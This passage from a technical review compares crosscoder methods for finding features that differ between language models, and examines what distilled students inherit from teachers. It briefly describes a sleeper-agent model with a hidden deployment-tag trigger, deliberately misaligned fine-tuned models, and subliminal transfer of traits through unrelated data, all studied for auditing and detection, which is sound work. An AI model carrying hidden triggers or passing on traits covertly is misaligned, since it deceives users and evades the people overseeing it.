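Features that really are exclusive to one model can still be hard to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with its fine-tuned version, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated contexts. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of features the dictionary can hold. Suppose that each time a feature is active, it reduces the error by 3 in each model it helps to rebuild, at a penalty of 1 per model. A shared feature then has a net benefit of 4, and an exclusive one only 2. If the dictionary can't hold every feature, an exclusive one has to be active more often to be included, which it can do by combining several concepts.

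They tested this explanation on synthetic activations. With 4,096 dictionary entries for 450 true features, shared and exclusive features were active about equally often. With 1,024 entries for 700 true features, the exclusive features were active more often. The second case is the relevant one for real models, because their dictionaries are probably much too small for all their features.

### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

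Minder's team developed latent scaling to find out whether the base model really lacks a supposedly chat-only feature. They take the feature's decoder vector from the chat model and find the multiple β of it that best fits some target y over many tokens t:

minimize Σ ‖β c(t) d_chat − y(t)‖²

where c(t) is the feature's activity. This is ordinary least squares, with the solution

β = Σ c(t) (d_chat · y(t)) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ c(t)²)

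They fit β to each model's reconstruction error, leaving the feature's own contribution in the chat model's error. They then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, the base model's error contains 0.4 of the concept and the chat model's contains 1. The decoder vector has length 0.6, so β is 0.67 for the base model and 1.67 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.4, which is the concept's true relative strength in the base model.

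A second ratio uses the two models' reconstructions as targets instead of their errors. If this ratio is as high as it is for shared features, other dictionary entries reconstruct the concept in the base model, which indicates decoupling. The team counted a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

On the middle layer of the two Gemma models, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this test. Some had error ratios as high as about 0.5.

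The team then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, so that tokens have an average of K active features (here, 100). BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, so it doesn't push useful decoder vectors to zero. It also makes decoupling inefficient, because a pair of duplicates uses two of the limited places where a shared feature would use one. The new crosscoder had fewer chat-only features by decoder length, but nearly all of them passed. For a fair comparison with the L1 crosscoder, the team also tested the new crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-leaning features, and more of them passed than in the L1 crosscoder, however strict the thresholds were.

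To test whether these features matter for behaviour, they added the features' chat-model contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens measured, adding the more chat-leaning half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half did slightly better than the higher-ranked half, so ranking by decoder length was not useful. When they ranked the same L1 features by latent scaling instead, the higher-ranked half did better.

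Even a good list of exclusive features misses much of the difference between the models. Adding the chat model's contributions for every feature in the crosscoder's dictionary closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the gap than the part it did.

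Many of the chat-only features were easy to interpret. Some were active when a user stated something false or asked about the model's feelings, and several corresponded to different reasons for refusing. One of these was active on a request for dangerous instructions but not on a prejudiced remark, and another was active on the remark but not on the request. Of all the chat-only features, 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark chat turns. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on these tokens alone closed at least as much of the gap as the best half of the features did. A dictionary trained only on matched windows of text, which leave these tokens out, could therefore miss much of what distinguishes two chat models.

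### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma's team address the competition between features directly. They set aside a small group S of features whose decoder vector must be the same in both models, and penalize the activity of this group less than that of the remaining features F:

penalty = λ_S Σ_S cᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ_F Σ_F cᵢ(‖d_A,i‖ + ‖d_B,i‖)

When S contained about 10,000 of the 250,000 features and λ_S was 0.1–0.2 times λ_F, the designated features captured much of what the models have in common. The features exclusive to one model were then active about as rarely as ordinary shared features, and most responded to a single recognizable pattern.

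The team tried this on a sleeper agent, a model that other researchers had trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the features exclusive to this model related to the phrase or the tag. This is encouraging, but the team describe their results as preliminary, and they already knew what to look for.

Oddly, the two models had nearly the same number of exclusive features in every comparison, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. For example, both the base model and the fine-tuned model had "exclusive" features for chatbot behaviour. Removing chat transcripts from the training data reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the symmetry remained. The team could reproduce this symmetry in synthetic data by giving both models the same features but making some of them active on partly different inputs.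 The crosscoder then represented each of these as two exclusive features. For instance, fine-tuning might only change which requests activate a base model's refusal feature. Counting that as one feature lost and one gained would greatly overstate the change.

### A crosscoder with dedicated features

Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to compare models with different architectures, and chose to reserve room for exclusive features instead. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into features for A only, features for B only, and shared features. If c_A, c_B and c_S are the corresponding parts of the code, P_A and P_B the decoders for the exclusive features, and S_A and S_B the decoders for the shared ones, then

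x̂_A = P_A c_A + S_A c_S

x̂_B = P_B c_B + S_B c_S

loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + α · aux

The auxiliary term reactivates inactive features. An A-only feature reads from and reconstructs only A, so B's reconstruction error doesn't affect it, and it can survive training without being useful to both models.

In the dedicated version of the crosscoder, an exclusive feature has a decoder norm share of exactly 1 for its own model because the design forces it. A standard crosscoder rarely produces shares that extreme. When the team trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average Llama share of 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen had an average Llama share of 0.17. In the dedicated version, the researcher also sets the number of exclusive features in advance. That number is not evidence of a difference between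 the models, since two identical models would get as many exclusive features as two very different ones.

To measure the downside of this approach, the team built a synthetic test with 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Of these, 102 were exclusive to one model, 51 for each. The team passed model B's directions through a random affine map to imitate a different architecture, then generated 800 million pairs of activations. They counted a concept as recovered if at least one decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

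Averaged over five seeds, the dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than concepts, which is probably the realistic case. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated features. The comparison is a little unfair to the design with designated shared features, because it forces both models to use the same decoder vector, while the random map gives the same concept different directions in A and B.

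The dedicated crosscoder also generally produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive features matched shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Such errors are hard to avoid when more space is reserved than needed. If a dictionary of 2,048 entries reserved 5% for model A, it would have 102 places for 51 concepts, so at least half would have to hold duplicates or something else. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that missing a feature in a safety audit is worse than flagging one too many, which is reasonable as long as someone checks the flagged features.

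### Llama against Qwen, and GPT-OSS against DeepSeek

For real models, the team trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. The main dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. It explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder, so reserving features did not make the reconstruction worse.

They first checked that the shared part of the dictionary aligned the two models by using it to translate three persona directions from Llama to Qwen. For each direction, they averaged Qwen's decoder vectors for the ten closest shared features and rescaled the result to the original length. The sycophancy direction worked well, and the direction for making things up made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The "evil" direction made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative, so the general intent carried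 over but not the exact behaviour. This check doesn't test the features exclusive to one model.

For those, the team devised an exclusivity score based on a stitching map, which they trained separately from the crosscoder:

1. Take a feature's decoder vector from its own model and map it into the other model's activation space.
2. Steer each model with its version of the vector, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
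3. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the two models' changes in behaviour are, from 1 to 5.
4. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 1 means the effect transferred almost perfectly, and a score of 5 means it didn't transfer at all. The team sampled 500 features of each kind and left out those that were inactive, hard to interpret or had no clear steering effect. The dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features mostly scored near 5, while many more of the standard crosscoder's most extreme features scored 1. Shared features scored about the same in both.

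The difference between the designs is probably real, since both went through the same test, but a score of 5 for a single feature is weak evidence that only one model has it. Chen and colleagues found for several languages that steering directions often fail to transfer even when the other model has its own direction for the same thing. The top-scoring features include hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years and a web-programming framework in Qwen. Qwen very likely has some representation of winter weather too.

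The formula in the paper's appendix may also contain an error. It adds the stitching map's constant offset to the mapped decoder vector, but a direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset should cancel out. If the code follows the formula, every transferred direction contains the same irrelevant vector, which would make some features look more exclusive to one model than they are. In the paper's examples, Qwen repeated phrases about "the user" when steered with a feature for floating islands and with one for legal deadlines. A shared extra vector could explain this, but so could very strong steering.

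The evidence is stronger for the features that the team highlights, because the team also tested them on relevant questions. One Qwen feature controls how closely answers on politically sensitive topics follow the Chinese government's position. Adding it produced propaganda-like text, and subtracting it produced more open answers to questions that Qwen normally refuses. A Llama feature controls claims of American superiority. The team steered each feature on 30 prompts and found a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. When asked about other countries, the steered models still brought up China or the United States, so the features don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

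The second comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In GPT-OSS, the team found a feature that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they turned the copyright feature up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they turned it down, the model stopped refusing but mostly made up the text the user asked for, so the feature controls refusal rather than the ability to recite. The team had not expected such a feature, so it is the best example of the method finding something new.

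They also found a government-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen3-8B model further, so the feature may have come from Qwen, and the finding isn't a fully independent replication.

### Variation between runs

The features found depend on the random seed and on how much space is reserved. Researchers trained five dedicated crosscoders and one standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen.

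| Feature | Standard | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government positions, broad (Qwen) | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| China's foreign lending (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
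| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |

The paper gives the success rate for American exceptionalism as two of three in one place and four of five in another. Both are correct because the lower figure counts only the three runs with 5% reserved, while the higher one also includes the runs with 1% and 3%. Three other Qwen features on narrow political topics appeared in only one of the three 5% runs.

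One run of the standard crosscoder is not enough to show that it cannot find a feature, since one of the five dedicated runs also missed American exceptionalism. Better evidence for the dedicated design is that the standard crosscoder's features were harder to find. Its broad Chinese government feature ranked only 1,898th by decoder norm share, so someone who inspected only the 1,310 most exclusive features, as many as the smallest dedicated partition holds, would have missed it.

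### What an exclusive feature means

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that most features in the exclusive partitions don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Of the 6,553 features reserved for Qwen, 5,129 were active and interpretable, compared with 4,133 for Llama. Claude classified 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important for safety. The large majority of these were about general topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking.

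Many of the exclusive features had near-duplicates in the other model's partition. Both partitions contained features for hacking instructions, medical misinformation and attempts to get around safety training, and the two models refused such requests in similar ways. The team suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The crosscoder's design could also have produced the duplicates, because training fills the places reserved for each model, and representing common concepts reduces the error more than representing rare ones. The team found no such duplicates for the political features. Llama had no exclusive feature for Chinese government positions, and Qwen had none for American exceptionalism.

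A feature can be exclusive to one model even when both models have the concept. Llama can generate a good explanation of the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, for example. The claim is only that Qwen has a direction for this position with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this direction affects Qwen's output. Llama might spread the same information over several features.

The method also doesn't show where a feature came from. A developer may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or the model may have picked it up from its training data. The team make no claim about which it was, and they recommend using the crosscoder for initial screening, followed by steering and behavioural tests.

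### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

Chaudhari and colleagues used the norm share to compare models with different architectures. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, whereas a dense model uses all its weights for every token. They trained one small model of each type on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's-style stories. Both models had five layers and the same number of weights active per token. They then trained a crosscoder on the output of the third layer, using BatchTopK and designated shared features. It explained about 87% of the variance.

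| Category | Features | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture-of-experts only | 910 | 4% |
| Dense only | 3,226 | 14% |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |

The team concludes that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer and more specialized features of its own, but the numbers don't support this very well. Features exclusive to that model were active more often than shared ones, and features exclusive to the dense model were active less often, which is the opposite of what more specialized mixture-of-experts features would predict. The paper also describes no correction for activation length. If the dense model had longer activations, more features would be counted as exclusive to it, especially with a cut-off this loose. The team also did not examine what any of the features respond to.

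The experiment is more useful as a test of the method. The low penalty that Mishra-Sharma's team recommend for designated features led to poor reconstructions, so the ratio had to be about 0.7 instead of the recommended 0.1–0.2. The distribution of norm shares also lacked the three clear peaks (one for each model and one for shared features) that crosscoders tend to show for a base model and its fine-tuned version, so the number of exclusive features depends heavily on the cutoff.

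With a standard crosscoder, many features had decoder vectors of similar length in both models but pointing in unrelated directions. Separately trained models have unrelated axes, so even a perfectly shared feature would usually have a cosine near zero between its two decoder vectors. Chaudhari's team instead took the unrelated directions as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. The designated features had cosines near 1 only because the method gives both models the same vector. A few features with cosines near −1 are harder to explain, because chance would almost never produce opposite directions in spaces this large.

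### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

When a developer fine-tunes a model on one narrow topic, nearly everything inside it stays the same. The few changes contribute so little to the reconstruction error that an ordinary crosscoder spends its active features on what the models have in common. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, deal with this by making the crosscoder predict the difference between the two models' activations as well:

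delta loss = ‖(x_tuned − x_base) − (D_tuned − D_base) c_Δ‖²

Here c_Δ is the code with the shared features set to zero. The method reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and allows more of them to be active at once. Only the other 80% can explain the difference. To make differences easier to see, the team also had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers.

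They tested the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately given an unusual behaviour:

- Six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports.
- Two believed a false fact, such as that bakers recommend a very hot oven for cakes.
- One hinted at a secret word without saying it.
- One had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

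For each model, the team took the three non-shared features with the highest norm share for the fine-tuned model and steered with them. A case counted as a success if steering and the most strongly activating texts both pointed to the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded in all ten cases, and the designated-shared-features method succeeded in six. Plain BatchTopK succeeded in four with 400 active features, and in four or five with 200 (the paper gives both numbers). The four cases that the designated-shared-features method missed all involved Llama models, and three were variants of the same experiment, so the gap between ten and six reflects fewer independent cases than it seems to.

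The successes varied in strength. For the model that preferred cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts but worked better on direct questions about favourite animals. Even on those questions, adding the feature to the base model made it express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

Steering the base model also gave clearer results. The base model normally disagreed with the false claim about ovens, but it agreed once the team added the feature's direction. Adding the direction for harmful advice made it give harmful advice. The base model could already respond to these directions, and fine-tuning seems to have made them active in new situations. A high norm share therefore doesn't show that the base model lacked the mechanism.

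A method designed to find differences might find them where there are none. Kassem and colleagues therefore ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All non-shared features had norm shares between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a consistent steering effect. This rules out the most basic kind of false positive, but the test is easy because identical copies have identical activations. The difference to be predicted is always zero, and the delta loss pushes the two decoders to be equal. A harder control would compare a model with a copy that has slightly different weights but the same behaviour. The crosscoder would then have real differences to explain, and the control would show whether any of them look like a new behaviour.

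## Which features a distilled student shares with its teacher

A distilled model can get its starting weights from one model and its training text from another. DeepSeek made the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family of small reasoning models by fine-tuning open-weight Qwen models on text from DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1, a much larger model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's model card for the 14-billion-parameter distilled version lists 800,000 training samples.

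If a student distilled from R1 started as a Qwen model, any feature it shares with Qwen was probably there before distillation. A feature that the student shares with R1 but not with Qwen is more likely to have come from the teacher, although the student and R1 could have developed it separately because reasoning text requires it. To find such a feature, researchers must compare all three models.

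No study discussed here makes that comparison. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared the student only with Qwen. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, trained the smallest R1-distilled model further by distillation from new teachers. They compared the result with the new teachers and the R1-distilled model, but not with R1 or the original Qwen model.

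### Comparing the student with Qwen

Baek and Tegmark trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features for each of three model sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters). They used middle-layer activations on 400 million tokens, half from R1's reasoning traces and half from general text. Their loss included an L1-type penalty, which can make shared features look exclusive to one model.

Most features had a decoder norm share near 0.5, so both models seem to have them. Some of the 100 features that leaned most towards the distilled model concerned reasoning. One was active where the model doubts its previous step, often with the word "wait", and another where it checks a result. Some of the features that leaned most towards Qwen were also active in such passages. Baek and Tegmark think these only detect the word "wait", partly because steering Qwen with them didn't make it correct itself more often.

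They then removed features to test their effect. For each word that signals a kind of reasoning, such as "Wait", "Therefore" or "Alternatively", they chose the features that were often active on that word and had a share above 0.5 for the distilled model. Setting these features to zero clearly lowered the word's score in the distilled model but hardly changed it in Qwen. But the selection rule favours this outcome, because each chosen feature has a longer decoder vector in the distilled model, so removing it takes more out of that model's activations.

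The steering tests avoid this problem. Adding one feature's decoder vector made the distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?" Adding another, which may be related to drawing conclusions, made it continue the sequence 16, 32, 48 in a few lines instead of deliberating at length. These directions therefore influence how the student reasons, but the experiment can't show whether R1 has similar ones.

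The 14B pair had the highest average share for the distilled model, which Baek and Tegmark take as a sign that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. But the students also started from different kinds of models. DeepSeek lists Qwen models specialized in mathematics for the 1.5B and 7B students and a general Qwen model for the 14B student, which may therefore have had more to learn. Longer activation vectors in the distilled model would also raise the average without adding any features.

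### Distilling the student again

Yu and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers. They trained the student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with each of three teachers. Before this training, the student averaged 41.6% accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Teacher | Relation to the student | Student afterwards | Teacher | Gap closed |
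| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | The same model after reinforcement learning | 56.6% | 60.5% | 80% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Larger, with reinforcement learning | 49.4% | 71.1% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Larger, also distilled from R1 | 43.5% | 62.0% | 9% |

Each teacher has its own BatchTopK crosscoder, trained on three models: the student before distillation, the student after distillation, and the teacher. The length of a feature's decoder vector for a model indicates whether that model has the feature, but not how often the feature is active in it. The joint code, which the crosscoder computes from all three models together, doesn't show this either, because any of the three could have made a feature active.

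Feeding the crosscoder one student at a time gives unreliable results. The two students' activations differ by only 7–12% of their length, so training determines the sum of their encoder vectors, w_B + w_O, but leaves the difference between the vectors close to its random starting value. Suppose both students' activations are the single number 1, and the feature's activity should also be 1. Encoder weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the right answer, but so do 0.1 and 0.9. Feeding in the original student alone gives 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, even though its activation is the same in both.

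The team's solution is the swap readout. It puts one student's activation h_s into both student inputs and leaves the teacher's activation h_T in place:

a_s = (w_B + w_O) · h_s + w_T · h_T + b

The feature counts as active if a_s exceeds a threshold. In the example, the result is now 1 for either set of weights. When one compares two versions of the student on the same token, the teacher's term cancels:

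a_after − a_before = (w_B + w_O) · (h_after − h_before)

Any change must therefore come from the student. The choice of readout makes a large difference in practice. Only about a third of the features active in either the swap readout or the student's own encoder were active in both.

### What on-policy distillation changed

No feature had more than half of its total decoder length in the distilled student. On 3 million held-out tokens, no feature was completely inactive in the teacher and active at least ten times in the student, or the reverse. Depending on the teacher, 98.2–99.6% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate (the share of tokens on which they are active) by less than 20%.

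The Skywork teacher dominated 42 features and the 7B R1-distilled teacher dominated 30. The student's average share of these features was 0.19 both before and after distillation, compared with the 0.33 that equal use by all three models would give. Yu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation only changes how the student uses the features it shares with its teacher, and doesn't create new features or transfer the teacher's own.

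The result for the 42 and 30 features is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the list includes only features that the teacher dominates. If distillation had copied a teacher's feature completely, the shares would be about 0 for the original student and 0.5 each for the distilled student and the teacher, so the feature wouldn't be on the list. The two students also had the same distribution of shares over the whole dictionary, which is better evidence against such copying.

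The swap readout could also miss a copied feature, because both readings include the teacher's activation. If w_T · h_T alone pushes a feature over the threshold, the feature counts as active in the student even before training.

None of the three settings had both a student that learned a lot and a teacher with many features of its own. Distillation from the JustRL teacher closed most of the gap, but that teacher dominated no features because it is a version of the student itself. The other two teachers had features of their own, but the student learned much less from them. The examples shown of these features respond mostly to text such as film titles, religious texts, place names and the dates of web posts, which would help little with the mathematics the student was practising. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that distillation can't transfer features at all, though it is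 good evidence that a student can improve by 15 percentage points while its features stay almost the same.

The student did come to use its features more like the teacher does. In the JustRL setting, many of the largest changes were in features for words that set the direction of what the model writes next. The table compares these features' firing rates with those in the original student.

| Feature active on | Distilled student | Teacher |
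| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait" | −35% | −34% |
| "So", "Therefore" | −35% | −36% |
| "maybe", "perhaps" | +42% | +52% |

Such features make up 0.4% of the dictionary but 12% of the 50 features that changed most. They made up 4% of the top 50 with the Skywork teacher and none of them with the 7B R1-distilled teacher.

### A warm-up and a causal test

Developers often fine-tune a student on some of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues tested this warm-up with a different pair, Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and a 4B Qwen3 model as the teacher. Fine-tuning on just 704 answers raised the student's accuracy after distillation from 17.6% to 22.0%.

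The warm-up didn't add any features either. The teacher had a share above 0.8 for 24 features before the warm-up and 25 after it. The warm-up again changed the firing rates, moving them about half as far as on-policy distillation does in the same direction. It also made changes that distillation alone did not, for example to features for the chat format, for mathematical notation and for laying out a plan step by step.

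To test whether these changes cause the improvement, the team intervened on the activations of a student that had skipped the warm-up:

1. At each token, compute the code of the student before the warm-up and the code of the student after it, using the swap readout.
2. Subtract the first code from the second and decode the difference into a change in activations.
3. Add that change to the middle layer of the student that skipped the warm-up, and let its later layers run as usual.

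They also subtracted the same change from a student that had received the warm-up. As a control, they randomly reassigned the changes to other features.

| Student | Unmodified | Real change | Shuffled change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without warm-up (change added) | 18.6% | 21.3% | 15.9% |
| With warm-up (change subtracted) | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |

Applying the real change in one direction transferred most of the benefit, and applying it in the other removed most of it. The test used only 100 problems, and the 95% intervals just exclude zero (0.5 to 6.0 points gained and 0.4 to 5.3 lost). The intervention also requires running the warmed-up student and the teacher alongside at every token. The result therefore supports the claim that the dictionary captures the useful change, but it doesn't show that turning a few features up or down by fixed amounts would reproduce the benefit.

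### When fine-tuning does seem to add features

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Dan Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from worked solutions by Qwen3-32B-Instruct, and the other learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They compared each trained model with its base model, but not with the 32B teacher.

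Fine-tuning on worked solutions produced many features with a share above 0.8 for the new model, some close to 1, but reinforcement learning produced few. The fine-tuned model's most exclusive features appeared early in training and mostly stayed the same, while those of the reinforcement-learning model kept changing.

Several differences from Yu's warm-up could explain the disagreement:

| | Dan Shi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
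| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | Separate 32B model | 4B model, also used for the later distillation |
| Training answers | Up to 47,000 | 704 |
| Weights trained | All | Small added matrices |
| Crosscoder | L1-type penalty | BatchTopK |

Yu and colleagues emphasize the teacher and the data. Their warm-up covered only the task that the student then practised, and it trained the student to imitate the same teacher. The amount of training also differed greatly. The warm-up used about 1,400 sequences, counting repeats, whereas Dan Shi's fine-tuning was heavy enough to damage other abilities. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after this fine-tuning, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 76.1%.

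The L1-type penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of crosscoder found few exclusive features in the reinforcement-learning models. But the penalty could exaggerate a real difference by making features look new when fine-tuning only strengthened them. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder on Dan Shi's models would show how many of the exclusive features remain.

DeepSeek's distillation resembles Dan Shi's experiment more than the warm-up, because it used 800,000 samples from a separate, much stronger model. Training on R1's text plausibly added reasoning features to Qwen, or greatly strengthened existing ones, and later on-policy distillation plausibly only adjusted their use. If so, Baek and Tegmark's results would fit with Yu's.

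### Which components survive in a smaller student

Haskins and Adams (2025) compared students directly with their teachers in *Distilled Circuits*. They compared attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They did not compare dictionary features. Their main pair was the 12-layer GPT-2 and its 6-layer student, DistilGPT2.

The task was to continue a number sequence embedded in short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Components were disabled one at a time to measure the drop in the model's preference for the right number over the previous one.

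| Function of the attention head | Change in GPT-2 | Change in DistilGPT2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting repeated kinds of element | −28% | No counterpart |
| Detecting numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moving numbers to the final token | −42% | −73% |
| Attending to the last number to find the next | −35% | −78% |

The student performs most of the same steps as the teacher but depends more on each attention head. Its feed-forward layer 4 resembles both layer 9 and layer 10 of the teacher, which Haskins and Adams interpret as a merger of the two. The teacher's layer 8, which pushes the teacher towards repeating the last number, has no close counterpart in the student.

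Some of this probably reflects how the student started rather than what it learned from the teacher's outputs. The matching heads have the same number within their layers: head 4 in the teacher's layer 4 and the student's layer 2, head 11 in layers 7 and 3, and head 1 in layers 9 and 4. With 12 heads per layer, three agreements would happen by chance about once in 1,700 cases. The distillation code from Hugging Face, which made DistilGPT2, starts a student from copies of the teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, counting from zero, which fits all three matches. The components that Haskins and Adams describe as missing or merged include layers 1, 8 and 10, which that procedure leaves out. GPT-2 is therefore probably the source of both the student's starting weights and its training signal, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

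Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score for a teacher and student on a given task:

A = (1/n) Σ S(c) · (1 − |I_T(c) − I_S(c)|)

The sum runs over the teacher's n components. S(c) is the similarity between component c and its closest counterpart in the student. I_T is the influence of c on the task, and I_S is the influence of its counterpart, each as a fraction of the influence of the most influential component in the same model.

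| Models | Score on number sequences |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its 4B student | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 0.95 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 and DistilBERT (not its student) | 0.77 |

The last row shows that models without a teacher–student relationship can still score well above zero. Averaging also hides the loss of individual components. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers. If a student matched 155 of these 156 components perfectly, but its counterpart to the most influential one had no influence, the score would still be 155/156, or 0.99.

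In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) measured how much closer training on outputs alone brings a student's components to its teacher's. They used a 1B Llama 3 student and an 8B Llama 3 teacher on a task that requires tracking which object is in which box. They paired attention heads that mattered about equally to the task and compared each pair by CKA on prompts the student had not seen in training.

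| Measure | Before training | Trained on outputs | Trained on outputs and CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average CKA of paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of the heads' causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Imitating the teacher's answers made the student better at the task but changed the paired heads only slightly. The higher CKA in the last column is expected, since the loss rewarded it. The second row is more informative, because the loss didn't directly reward causal importance. That row suggests that developers who want a student to share the teacher's mechanism may have to train for it explicitly.

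### A student with only one source

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of what a teacher's outputs can pass on. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) trained 20 small networks (ResNet-18) to imitate a larger one (ResNet-152) on CIFAR-100, which contains 100 classes of small photographs. They also trained 20 teachers and 20 baseline networks, which had the student's architecture but learned from the ordinary labels. Because the student and teacher have different architectures, if the students resemble the teacher more than the baselines do, the extra similarity must come from the teacher's outputs.

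Their features were the 50 directions of greatest variance in each network's last layer before the output, rather than features from a sparse dictionary. They grouped directions that were correlated across networks.

| Networks | Features in common |
| --- | --- |
| Student and teacher | 170 |
| Student and baseline | 132 |
| Baseline and teacher | 96 |

The student had more features in common with the teacher than with networks of its own architecture. It also used about as many features per image as the teacher (60 versus 59), whereas the baseline used 71. This is the most direct evidence here that distillation can make a student's features more like its teacher's.

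However, the layer is only one step from the outputs the student learned to imitate, so its features may be much more similar to the teacher's than those in the middle layers that the language-model studies examined. It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on this particular teacher. Kang and Kim think the teacher's probabilities act partly as a regularizer, which discourages features that are useful for only a few images. Training on labels softened without a teacher would show whether any such regularizer has the same effect.

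### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait from training data that contain no reference to it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even after the team had filtered out any reference to the trait. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student started from different weights.

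Their theory explains why common starting weights would help. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's plus a small change Δ, and J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step on the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

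The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from unrelated weights, Δ has no particular meaning in its weight space, and the argument fails.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed an explanation of subliminal learning based on activations. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, much as steering does. They measured this shift as the average difference between activations with the instruction and with a neutral one. They compared the student's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a shift in nearly the same direction.

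Interventions supported this account. Removing the direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Steering the original model with the student's shift produced the preference without any fine-tuning. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference, so one direction explains much of the effect but perhaps not all of it.

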